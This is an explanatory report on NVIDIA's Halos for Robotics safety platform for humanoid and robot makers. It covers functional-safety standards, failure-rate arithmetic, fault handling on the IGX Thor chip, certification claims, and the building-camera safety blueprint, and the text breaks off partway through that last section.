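# NVIDIA's safety platform for robot and humanoid makers

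## What NVIDIA supplies and what robot safety standards require

Halos for Robotics is a set of safety hardware, software, tools and inspection services that the American chip company NVIDIA offers to robot makers. NVIDIA launched it on 22 June 2026 as an extension of its safety system for self-driving cars. It is intended for makers of industrial arms, wheeled warehouse vehicles and humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape. Many humanoid makers already use NVIDIA's computers, simulators and trained models, so NVIDIA's safety decisions can affect many different robots.

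"We do not build robots at Nvidia," Deepu Talla, the company's vice president for robotics, told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. The article put robotics at about 1% of NVIDIA's revenue. The robot maker chooses the motors, brakes and battery, assembles the robot and is responsible for the finished product.

### The products and where they sit in a robot

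A humanoid needs a computer to process signals from its cameras and joints. It also needs a robot policy, a trained model that turns camera images, instructions and joint readings into movements. NVIDIA supplies both, along with simulators where makers train the policy before trying it on a real robot.

| Product | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | On the robot | General robot computer; runs perception and the robot policy |
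| IGX Thor | On the robot or in the building | Industrial computer with supported functional-safety features |
| Holoscan Sensor Bridge | Between sensors, motors and IGX Thor | Carries their data over Ethernet |
| Isaac GR00T | Software on the robot, plus development tools | Open robot models that makers adapt to their own machines |
| Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | In the maker's data centre | Simulate robots and train policies, thousands of copies at a time |
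| Isaac OS | Software on the robot | Connects AI models, sensors, controls and hardware |
| Halos Core | Software on IGX Thor | Base safety software; gathers hardware faults and passes them on |
| Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint | Cameras and computers in the building | Open-source code that slows, stops or frees a robot according to where people are |
| Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab | A service | Inspects how a maker has integrated the Halos parts |

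Jetson Thor and IGX Thor use the same family of chip but differ in safety support. ifeng's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026) lists Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion four-bit calculations a second and 128 GB of memory, and NVIDIA gives the same figures for IGX Thor. Halos for Robotics runs on IGX Thor, while many humanoids carry Jetson Thor. NVIDIA also offers up to ten years of software support for IGX Thor.

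NVIDIA's current product page, *Robotics Safety*, distinguishes inside-out safety, which relies on sensors that the robot carries, from outside-in safety, which relies on cameras and computers in the building. The Outside-In Safety Blueprint is named after the second kind, which can cover a blind corner before the robot gets there.

### From GR00T to Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA (2024) announced the GR00T project and Jetson Thor on 18 March and named nine humanoid companies as users of the upcoming platform, including Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Figure AI and Unitree. It described Jetson Thor's chip as having an "integrated functional safety processor". Exactly a year later, NVIDIA (2025) released GR00T N1, its first open model for humanoids.

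NVIDIA launched Halos that same month, for cars only. It brought together the company's automotive chips, its DriveOS operating system for vehicles, its simulation tools and an inspection laboratory. NVIDIA first extended Halos to robots on 11 June 2025, as Demaitre (2025) reported from the company's Paris conference in *NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse, and Halos to aid European robotics developers*. The extension was modest. In *European Robot Makers Adopt NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse and Halos*, NVIDIA's Madison Huang listed safety software for the IGX computer, a combined design for sensors and computer, and an AI "inspector" to monitor robots at work. The laboratory also gained accreditation for robots. Rev Lebaredian, an NVIDIA vice president, told Demaitre that the big difference between driving and robotics was maturity, since self-driving had been in production at scale for longer.

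Jetson Thor went on general sale on 25 August 2025, and NVIDIA (2025) named Agility, Boston Dynamics and Figure among its early adopters. On 1 June 2026, NVIDIA added an open reference design for a humanoid, built on Jetson Thor and GR00T and intended for research laboratories (NVIDIA, 2026). Halos for Robotics followed three weeks later. NVIDIA (2026) described Agility, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, as the first company to build parts of Halos for Robotics into a robot. At launch, Halos Core and the building-camera software were both available to developers in early access.

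In Berlin on 21 October 2026, NVIDIA released Isaac OS and Isaac Lab 3.0, and the Munich company Agile Robots announced a second reference humanoid, Agile ONE SN, for early 2027. The robot has NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computer and GR00T robot model. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes the Halos safety system as a "planned integration", and ifeng also described that work as unfinished.

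NVIDIA introduced its newest release, GR00T 2, on 9 November at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. Its training data include 100,000 hours of human activity recorded from the person's own viewpoint. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that across 50 tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded 71% of the time on average after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five.

### Functional safety: stopping for a person

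Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective function working correctly even when components fail. The most familiar such function in robotics is stopping the robot before it reaches a person, such as a worker who steps out from behind a rack.

To stop a robot before it reaches a worker, a sensor must detect the worker, a processor must determine that the worker is too close, and the drives or brakes must then bring the robot to rest. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, the worker walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second (a usual design figure for walking speed) and the whole sequence takes half a second, the gap can shrink by (1 + 1.6) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres before the robot stops. The sensor therefore has to detect the worker from more than 1.3 metres away, with a margin.

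Engineers call a fault that makes the robot stop unnecessarily a safe failure, because it is inconvenient but hurts no one. If a camera freezes on its last image of an empty aisle and the robot keeps walking when it should stop, that is a dangerous failure. Much of functional-safety engineering consists of making dangerous failures rare, or detecting faults quickly enough to force a stop. Designers do this by duplicating parts, running self-tests and having one processor check another.

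How rare is rare enough? Three scales set the target, one for each family of standards:

- SIL, the safety integrity level of the general standard IEC 61508, runs from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 means between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.
- PL, the performance level of the machinery standard ISO 13849, runs from a to e. PL d covers the same hourly range as SIL 2, and PL e the same range as SIL 3.
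- ASIL, the automotive safety integrity level of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, runs from A to D. Engineers assign it by judging how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver or others could control it.

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) does not convert directly into a safety integrity level (SIL), partly because an ASIL takes into account whether a driver could prevent harm, and a warehouse robot has no driver. This matters because NVIDIA's parts were originally developed for cars.

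Even a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours adds up across a fleet. If 1,000 robots each run 4,000 hours a year, they run 4 million hours in total. At SIL 2, they would have between 0.4 (4,000,000 × 10⁻⁷) and 4 (4,000,000 × 10⁻⁶) dangerous failures a year. At SIL 3, they would have between 0.04 and 0.4. These are failures of the stopping function, which can cause injury only if someone is in the robot's path before the fault is discovered. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that China's industry ministry and its state-assets regulator want capacity to deploy humanoids at the 10,000-unit scale. With the same hours per robot, 10,000 robots would have between 4 and 40 such failures a year at SIL 2.

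The limit on dangerous failures also applies to the whole chain of parts that stops the robot. For example, a camera might have 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a computer 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a braking system 6 × 10⁻⁷. Each rate falls within SIL 2 on its own, but they add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the SIL 2 limit. A robot maker can therefore use a computer with an excellent rating and still have a stopping function that misses its target.

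### What the failure rate leaves out

All these figures count random hardware faults, such as a worn contact or a flipped memory cell. Design mistakes are systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do, and adding spare hardware doesn't remove them. IEC 61508 addresses them through rules about how engineers specify, write, review and test a system. In its safety brief for IGX, NVIDIA makes separate claims for the two kinds of failure. For its development process, it claims compliance up to ASIL D and compatibility up to SIL 3. For random hardware faults, it claims lower levels, ASIL B and compatibility up to SIL 2, with SIL 3 for one separate set of monitoring processors on the chip.

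The hourly rate does not include a neural network's mistakes. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a person detector misses one worker in every 10,000 encounters, perhaps when the worker is crouching behind a pallet, and that each robot meets ten workers an hour. That makes 10⁻³ misses per hour, a thousand times the upper limit of SIL 2, or 4,000 a year across the fleet of 1,000. All the hardware would be working correctly, so the computer's SIL 2 rating would still be accurate, but it would not protect the workers the detector missed.

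A trained network's design is also harder to review. An engineer can check a hand-written rule ("if anything is nearer than 1.3 metres, stop") against its specification line by line, but can't do the same with a network's millions of numerical weights. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the network's training data, from tests and from monitors that flag unfamiliar images.

### Why a legged robot cannot simply switch off

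The response to almost any fault in a caged industrial arm is to cut the power. Brakes then clamp the joints so the arm stays where it is, and the cage keeps people out of reach. Engineers call this condition a safe state.

Cutting the power does not reliably make a two-legged robot safe. Its motors keep it upright by continuously correcting its balance, and without power it may fall onto the person it was supposed to stop for. Agile Robots' humanoid is small, at 1.4 metres tall and 40 kilograms according to ifeng. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres in a fall, it releases 40 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 235 joules, about as much as a 24-kilogram sack dropped from one metre.

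Agility's latest humanoid takes another approach and drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Kneeling brings its weight close to the floor, but it takes time, and the motors, joint sensors, battery and balance software must keep working throughout the movement. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the sensors have to detect people much earlier than they would for an arm with brakes. Parts that had no role in the safety of a caged arm now add their failure rates to that of the safety system. If the fault is in a knee motor, the robot may not be able to kneel at all.

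*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. Far fewer dealt with standards, and the review found that adaptation of the main safety standards lagged behind the technology.

The comparison with cars is only partly reassuring. A car stays upright when it brakes to a halt, even if it stops in a bad place, but a humanoid may fall. eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*, published when NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, pointed out another difference: a humanoid must work at close quarters and cannot simply avoid all physical contact.

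### What each standard covers

Five documents come up repeatedly in NVIDIA's safety material and in the debate about humanoids. None of the published ones deals with balance.

| Document | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in any industry; source of the SIL scale | Published |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine control systems; source of the PL scale | Published |
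| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and their integration into a workplace (Part 2) | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Use of AI in and around safety functions | Published as a technical report |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Committee draft |

IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 cover the reliability of protective functions and apply to presses and conveyors as well as robots. Neither determines which functions a humanoid needs. Standards for particular machines do that, but they leave gaps for humanoids. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, treats the robot as an "incomplete machine", because an arm becomes complete only when somebody gives it a tool and a task. It also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. According to the 2025 proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade association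 MTA circulated in *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal*, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482 for service robots does not address industrial sites. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather describes similar gaps on behalf of ASTM, another standards body, and adds untrained users to the risks that existing standards overlook.

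ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the industrial part of that gap. It defines these robots as ones that need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose travel is entirely under a human operator's control. A second part is planned on integrating dynamically stable robots into a workplace.

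The text still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, the start of consultation on the committee draft, and public listings showed no later stage by early December. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component maker with a seat in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028. Work on a parallel European version began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Until the ISO standard is published, a firm can sell a walking factory robot that no dedicated international safety standard covers.

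Humanoids for homes and shops come under ISO 13482 instead. A new edition had reached final draft by June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* mentions conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and additional material on functional safety.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs but sets no requirements. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. NVIDIA lists the report beside IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 when it writes of ensuring that Digit's software meets "rigorous standards", but "meets" is too strong for a document without requirements. A successor with more force, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation when NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics.

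China may adopt binding rules sooner. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua. On 2 December the ministry invited comment on plans for nine compulsory national standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The requirements have yet to be drafted.

### A working robot can still do harm

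Behavioural safety is about whether a working robot chooses harmless actions, including when someone tells it to do something dangerous. Everything so far concerns a robot that fails to carry out a protective function.

A humanoid can create a hazard even if its stopping function would pass an assessment under IEC 61508. For example, a supervisor in a hurry might tell the robot to stack boxes against a fire exit. With its cameras and processors working properly, the robot would stop if anyone came close, but if nobody is nearby, it would carry out the instruction and block the exit.

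The two kinds of safety overlap. If a robot policy swings an arm towards a worker, a good stopping function halts it, whatever the reason for the swing. But this only works for hazards that an engineer can express in advance as a distance, a speed or a force. It doesn't prevent a blocked exit or stop the robot from handing a child a cup of bleach, because the danger in those cases depends on what the action means.

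Halos for Robotics deals almost entirely with functional safety. According to NVIDIA's technical account, the decision software can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily suspend its onboard safety functions, depending on where people and machines are. The account doesn't describe any function for refusing a dangerous order. NVIDIA's product page does mention AI models that teach a robot how to act in hazardous scenarios, without naming one.

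The published results for robot policies also do not give a failure rate for harmful behaviour. Docca's 95% for GR00T 2 is the share of tasks the robot finished. A robot attempting ten tasks an hour at that success rate would fail about once every two hours, and most of those failures would presumably be a dropped part or a missed cable. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour, fewer than one in 500,000 of those failures could be dangerous. A trial of 50 tasks cannot show that, and NVIDIA does not claim that it does.

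Regulators have begun to write behavioural rules, though more for companionship than for factory work. Zhou and Zhang reported that the ethics standard China's ministry is planning would require humanoids to keep reminding people that they are robots and to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. Comments on the plan close on 9 December 2026.

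## Design documents: from self-driving cars to the IGX Thor robot computer

Halos for vehicles, which NVIDIA extended to robots, covers a self-driving car's development and its operation on the road. NVIDIA divides it into platform safety (the chip, the car's computer and its operating system), algorithmic safety (the driving software) and ecosystem safety, which includes the inspection laboratory. DGX machines in a data centre train the driving models, machines running the Omniverse and Cosmos simulators test them, and an AGX computer runs them in the car.

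The driving software pairs a single large model, which turns sensor data directly into a path, with older modular code that detects objects and plans a route in separate stages. Two methods that work differently are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. NVIDIA describes no such pairing in its launch post for Halos for Robotics. It lists Halos Core and safety blueprints as the software that robot makers can use now, and says its robotics middleware is available "but not yet for safety applications".

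### What the engineering record counts

The launch post cites more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, the equivalent of 1,800 engineers working for a decade. It also lists over 21 billion safety-assessed transistors, over 7 million lines of safety-assessed code, 22,000 safety monitors, more than 330 research papers, and more than 30 certificates and assessment reports.

NVIDIA's totals measure effort and scope. The transistor count shows how much silicon assessors examined, but not how often the chip fails. Seven million lines of assessed code indicate the program's size rather than its quality, and a larger program has more places for mistakes. None of the totals is a rate, which a safety record needs, such as dangerous hardware failures per hour, missed pedestrians per encounter or collisions per million kilometres.

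The totals are also rather imprecise. In a press release on the same day as the launch post, NVIDIA (2026) put the engineering effort at more than 18,600 years. Thirteen months earlier, NVIDIA (2025) put it at 15,000 years, with the same rounded figures for transistors and code. In its vehicle safety report, NVIDIA mentions "more than 1,500 engineer-years" spent on its automotive safety process. That may be a narrower category, or one of the figures may have a misplaced zero.

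The effort still has some value, because safety standards rely on careful engineering to prevent design mistakes. A company with thousands of engineering years of experience has probably learned to do this well, at least for cars.

### Does the vehicle work carry over to robots?

NVIDIA argues in the launch post that its vehicle foundation "doesn't need to be rebuilt for robotics" because the robot version shares the same development procedures, tools and family of standards. The point about standards is a good one because ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, was adapted from the general standard IEC 61508, so NVIDIA is partly returning to the original. QNX, which supplies an operating system for one version of Halos Core, also presents its work with NVIDIA as an extension of a proven vehicle architecture. The argument holds better for some parts of the system than for others.

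The development process carries over best from cars to robots. In NVIDIA's account of its vehicle work, engineers list hazards, set a safety goal for each and turn the goals into requirements for hardware and software. They then work out how each part could fail, trace possible accidents back to their causes and look for any single event that could disable two parts at once. They also inject faults to see whether the design copes. These steps apply equally to robots, but the hazards are different. An analysis of a car braking on a motorway doesn't cover a robot dropping a box on someone's foot, so a robot maker has to go through the process again from the first step.

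The chip carries over too, with some conditions. IGX Thor and the DRIVE AGX Thor car computer both use NVIDIA's Thor chip, and a memory cell fails in much the same way in either. But a car driven an hour a day runs 365 hours a year, while the warehouse robots in the earlier fleet example each run 4,000. At the same hourly failure rate, each robot would have about eleven times as many chip failures a year as each car.

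Robots may also test themselves less often than cars. The chip's In-System Test looks for latent faults, which cause no trouble until another fault exposes them. On the previous generation, IGX Orin, the test runs at power-on, according to NVIDIA's guide *Safety Features*. A commuter's car starts at least twice a day, but a robot that charges without shutting down could run for weeks between tests. If IGX Thor's test works the same way, the robot's maker would need to schedule restarts.

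Halos Core is the next generation of DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, so robot makers get software that has been used in cars for years. But a certificate applies only to a particular version. The vehicle safety report cites an ASIL D certificate for DriveOS 6.0, and the Thor chip uses DriveOS 7. NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes* lists the differences in the software for the Functional Safety Island, the chip's separate monitoring processors. NVIDIA merged two components into one, cut the longest period of one timer from 512 to 255 milliseconds and removed support for customers' calibration data. Changes like these are routine, but somebody has to assess the software again. According to the June press release, outside inspectors had examined Halos Core against the vehicle standard and were still examining it for robots.

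Much less of the sensing carries over. For cars, NVIDIA offers a reference design with a complete set of cameras, radars, ultrasonic sensors and lidars, which measure distance with lasers. Robot makers instead get the Holoscan Sensor Bridge, which carries data from whatever sensors they choose. NVIDIA's driving software also uses more than 20 neural networks, and much of their work is finding things like traffic lights, stop lines and lane edges. A humanoid needs a network that can find a hand on a conveyor belt or a worker kneeling behind a pallet.

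Robots also work in different surroundings from cars. A self-driving car has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself. If heavy rain degrades the sensors, NVIDIA's design hands control to the driver, or brings the car to a safe stop if the danger is serious. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that nearly everyone knows, while in a warehouse people crouch, reach across the robot's path and leave trolleys in the aisle.

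ISO 21448, a separate standard for cars, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian. For AI in robots, NVIDIA cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sets no requirements, and its unfinished successor.

The safe state carries over least from cars to humanoids, though part of it still applies. A highly automated car can't rely on a driver to take over, so NVIDIA's vehicle safety report requires it to keep operating after a failure until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a controlled stop. A humanoid likewise needs its computers to keep working while it kneels after a failure, but the vehicle work doesn't address balance.

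IGX has also taken on a more demanding safety role. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, part of the IGX Orin specification, distinguishes protection on the machine, such as a circuit that cuts power to one robot arm, from a platform that supervises several machines and warns of trouble early. It assigns IGX Orin mainly to supervision and describes protection on the machine as having the most stringent certification requirements. Agility is now building IGX Thor into the system that its humanoid, Digit, uses to detect people, which makes the computer part of the protection on the machine.

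### One hardware fault, from memory cell to stop signal

NVIDIA describes fault handling in the most detail for IGX Orin and the DRIVE AGX Thor car computer, two relatives of IGX Thor. Its June 2026 product brief shows that IGX Thor has the same main parts, though some details and timings may differ. Suppose a humanoid is carrying a box down an aisle when several bits flip in the memory that holds a worker's position.

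1. The memory hardware detects the corruption. On IGX Orin it stores 2 check bytes with every 32 bytes of data, then recalculates them at each read. If the two versions disagree, it reports an error.
2. The Safety Extension Package, a service within Halos Core, supplies the software that collects such errors and passes them on. It also has a route for errors that programs detect. NVIDIA's *Safety Extension Package (SEP) Developer Guide* describes it as a framework that supports safety functions, so the maker still has to write the function that stops the robot.
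3. The error reaches the Functional Safety Island and interrupts one of its processors. On the Orin chip, the island has four pairs of processors. Both members of a pair run the same instructions, and a disagreement between them reveals a fault in the pair itself.
4. The island reports the error to the safety microcontroller, a separate chip on the circuit board, by two routes. It sends a message over a serial link and signals on an error pin. In normal operation the pin keeps switching between high and low voltage, so a pin that sticks also counts as a failure. According to NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*, the microcontroller in a DRIVE AGX Thor car checks the pin every millisecond and exchanges messages every 10 milliseconds.
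5. The microcontroller triggers the response. In the car, it hands a critical failure to the customer's own software, which has to bring the vehicle to a safe state. On IGX Orin, NVIDIA's default firmware sends a STOP command to another chip, which the customer programs to halt the machine.

The reporting takes very little time. If the robot and worker approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, as in the earlier stopping example, the gap shrinks by 2.6 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. The robot maker's own software and brakes will probably account for most of the delay.

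A crashed program can take much longer to cause a stop. IGX Orin's firmware sends PAUSE when it loses contact with a monitoring program on the main processor. According to NVIDIA's test instructions, it does this within 3 seconds and sends STOP only if the program has not recovered within three minutes. The gap between robot and worker shrinks by 7.8 metres in 3 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a computer that supervises a production line, but a walking robot would need a faster check. The robot's maker could add one by adapting the source code provided in NVIDIA's *Customization of SMCU Firmware*, but would then have to justify the change to a certifier.

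The reset after a memory error is a harder problem for a humanoid. On DRIVE AGX Thor, an error that the hardware cannot correct triggers a hard reset of the whole chip. IGX Orin also restarts, taking the damaged page of memory out of service as it does. The emergency-stop button on the IGX Orin developer kit switches the computer off. If the robot's balance software ran on the same chip, the robot would lose control of its legs just as it was told to stop. A maker using IGX Thor needs to find out whether it resets in the same way. If it does, another computer has to control the kneeling movement.

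NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, part of its vehicle documentation, warns that the reporting queue for two types of storage holds only one error. A critical error may therefore be lost if it arrives while a minor one is in the queue. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from these devices as critical, which is safer but would cause more unnecessary stops.

The Functional Safety Island has its own power supply and clock, and firewalls separate it from the rest of the chip. However, NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* explains that on Orin the main chip's start-up software loads the island's programs, and that the island has no permanent memory. The island therefore needs the rest of the chip whenever it starts, and an outside device to keep a history of faults.

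### Which boards include the safety microcontroller

Every Thor chip in the IGX range includes the island. The larger T7000 board and both developer kits also have the safety microcontroller, but NVIDIA lists only the island for the IGX T5000, the compact module that best suits a robot's body.

A humanoid maker that chooses the T5000 therefore has to design a microcontroller into its own circuit board and adapt firmware for it. The modules cost $5,499 each in quantities of a thousand or more, according to NVIDIA's price list. The $7,000 Developer Kit Mini combines the same module with a microcontroller, but NVIDIA does not intend it for finished products.

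The T5000 also fits circuit boards designed for Jetson Thor, the computer in many existing humanoids. That makes an upgrade easy, but changing the module will not add a safety microcontroller to an old board that lacks one.

### Linux alone, or Linux with QNX

Halos Core comes in two configurations. The simpler one runs Linux on the main processors, with small real-time operating systems on the safety island and the microcontroller. A real-time operating system responds within a known time limit, which matters for stopping a robot. Here, a designer could run the AI software under Linux and have the safety island make the final decision to stop the robot.

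The other configuration adds QNX, a real-time operating system long used in certified safety products. NVIDIA's hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines, gives Linux and QNX their own shares of the main processors. The person detector might run under Linux while QNX runs the code that checks distances and triggers a stop. If the detector crashes or uses up its memory, QNX should keep running.

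Engineers call this freedom from interference, and a maker has to demonstrate it before running ordinary and safety-critical software on the same chip. The Thor hardware helps somewhat. Memory controls keep each virtual machine out of the other's data, firewalls restrict traffic inside the chip, and a watchdog monitors jobs on the graphics processor. But both virtual machines use the same main processors, so a hardware fault there could affect both. That is a good reason to keep the island and the microcontroller even with QNX installed.

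QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* describes QNX OS for Safety 8.0 "along with NVIDIA IGX Thor" as pre-certified up to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Further down, QNX attributes the certification evidence to its operating system alone. The narrower description is more reliable, because NVIDIA rates most of the Thor chip at SIL 2 for random hardware faults, and running certified software on the chip does not raise that rating.

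Firms that want QNX on IGX Thor must have NVIDIA approve their intended use, deployment environment and readiness, then buy QNX licences.

### The connection to sensors and motors

All of this helps only if the computer receives good data and its stop command reaches the motors. According to NVIDIA, the Holoscan Sensor Bridge sends sensor data over Ethernet directly into the graphics processor's memory, which reduces delay by bypassing the main processor.

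NVIDIA says the bridge has end-to-end safety protocols "up to SIL 2". Such a protocol usually adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message, and the receiver rejects messages that arrive damaged, late or out of order. That would catch a broken cable or a network switch that repeats old data. The bridge can also encrypt the traffic and check that a device is genuine, which makes it harder for an intruder to substitute a false camera feed.

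It would not necessarily catch a camera that freezes internally and keeps sending its last image in newly numbered messages. Halos Core includes watermarking and camera-testing services for that fault. A dirty lens is a different problem because the camera works and every message is valid, but the smear may hide the worker.

Edge Safety Link connects IGX Thor to safety-related sensors and to actuators, the parts that move or brake the robot. In the product brief, NVIDIA describes it as infrastructure on which developers can implement established industrial protocols such as PROFIsafe, CIP Safety and FSoE (Fail Safe over EtherCAT). With these protocols, a motor drive typically stops if it no longer receives valid messages, so cutting the cable has the same effect as sending a stop command. NVIDIA's partner Acontis supplies software for FSoE. The robot maker still has to choose drives that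 support one of the protocols and decide what a leg should do when valid messages stop arriving.

### What the June 2026 brief claims

The two-page product brief is more carefully worded than most of NVIDIA's marketing. The table lists the brief's claims for the development process and for random hardware faults.

| What the claim covers | ISO 26262, road vehicles | IEC 61508, general industry |
|---|---|---|
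| Process for developing the chip | Compliant up to ASIL D | Compatible up to SIL 3 |
| Process for developing Halos Core | Compliant up to ASIL D | Compatible up to SIL 3 |
| Random faults in the Thor chip | Meets ASIL B | Compatible up to SIL 2 |
| Random faults in the Functional Safety Island | No separate level given | Compatible up to SIL 3 |

NVIDIA claims that its process is "compliant" with the car standard but only "compatible" with the industrial one, a term the brief doesn't define. It probably means that NVIDIA expects the evidence it gathered for cars to support a SIL 3 assessment too. That is reasonable because the standards are closely related, but a robot maker needs the assessment itself.

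NVIDIA is less careful elsewhere. In a March 2026 post, it wrote that IGX Thor "complies with ISO 26262 and IEC 61508" but described the integrity levels as targets. On its current product page, it refers to "certified hardware (IGX)", then advises readers to check the certification documents for the applicable configuration and scope. Where the descriptions conflict, a buyer should go by the brief and those documents.

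The process levels are also higher than the levels for random faults, which even a careful process cannot rule out. Under ISO 26262's targets, a design must prevent at least 90% of random faults from defeating a safety function on their own for ASIL B, and at least 99% for ASIL D. If a chip had 1,000 potentially dangerous faults per billion hours, 100 would get through at 90% and 10 at 99%. The Thor chip as a whole meets the ASIL B target.

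SIL 3 for random faults applies only to the island. The island could easily run a simple rule at that level, such as "stop if a person is nearer than 1.3 metres", but a neural network has to estimate the distance first. That network will normally run on the graphics processor, where the SIL 2 figure applies. A stopping function that depends on a single chain of parts cannot have a higher level than its weakest part.

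A recognised way to meet a higher requirement is to combine two lower-rated channels that are sufficiently independent. NVIDIA says that developers can do this by pairing the chip's engines, for example the graphics processor with the main processor. The February 2026 edition of NVIDIA's brief includes two-channel examples for ISO 13849, the machinery standard, that combine NVIDIA's parts with customers' software and other firms' hardware. Independence is difficult to achieve because two neural networks trained on the same data may both miss the same crouching worker, even if they run on separate processors.

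The ASIL D claim for software development also changed between editions. In February it covered the Safety Extension Package, and by June it covered Halos Core, which is much broader and includes Linux in both configurations. Thousands of outside programmers wrote the Linux kernel without following NVIDIA's process. The brief does not explain how the claim applies to their code, so a maker who wants to run a safety function under Linux should ask NVIDIA.

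### What the robot maker still has to prove

NVIDIA says its pre-assessed parts let makers concentrate their certification work on "their own application logic". The saving is real, because a small humanoid company could not afford to analyse a chip with billions of transistors and would struggle to write a partitioned operating system.

The robot maker still has substantial work to do. For the worker who steps out from behind a rack, it first has to establish how severe and how likely the injury could be, and from that how reliable the stopping function must be. It has to show that the sensors cover the space around the robot, including the area below a box it is carrying, and that the detector finds people in the postures and clothing common at that site. It then has to measure the time between the worker first appearing and the robot coming to a stop, with the processors under full load.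 The maker also needs failure figures for the motors, joint sensors and battery, which have to come from other suppliers or its own tests.

The maker also has to show that it used NVIDIA's parts correctly, and the brief lists the documents for this. A safety manual normally states the conditions under which a supplier's claims hold, such as which self-tests to run and how often. A failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) lists the ways each part can fail, how often, and what share of failures the diagnostics catch. An application note, *IGX Thor in Safety-Related Systems*, gives further example designs and advice on standards for industrial machinery, farm vehicles and aircraft.

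NVIDIA provides the application note only under a confidentiality agreement. Chip suppliers commonly do this because such a document can reveal a lot about a design. A certifier can still read the note by signing the same agreement, but the warehouse that buys the robot, the people who work beside it and outside researchers cannot compare the finished machine with NVIDIA's advice.

The public brief does not include failure rates either. SIL 2 covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the whole stopping function has to stay below the upper limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the chip accounts for 2 × 10⁻⁷, that leaves 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensors, motors and brakes. If it accounts for 8 × 10⁻⁷, only 2 × 10⁻⁷ is left for them, and the maker may need a second set of brakes.

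## Published code: using building cameras to control a robot's safety functions

NVIDIA has published much more about its building-camera software, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, than about the chip in IGX Thor. The company provides source code, installation guides and two worked examples, so an outsider can trace a decision from the camera to the command.

The main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers at a warehouse dock. According to NVIDIA, the sensors on such forklifts can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which slows the forklift to a crawl or stops it. The blueprint temporarily suspends ("mutes") the forklift's own safety system while the building cameras show nobody nearby. This speeds up loading, but the forklift's sensors no longer serve as a backup if the cameras miss a worker.

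### From camera images to a command

Suppose a worker walks towards a trailer while the forklift is inside it. The cameras send video to NVIDIA's warehouse video software, which uses a neural network called RT-DETR to find people and forklifts, then tracks each one. The installer has marked a restricted area around the trailer's gate and a tripwire, a virtual line across the entrance. When the worker enters the area or crosses the line, the software publishes an event through Kafka, a messaging system. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, makers can substitute another detector if it sends messages in the same format.

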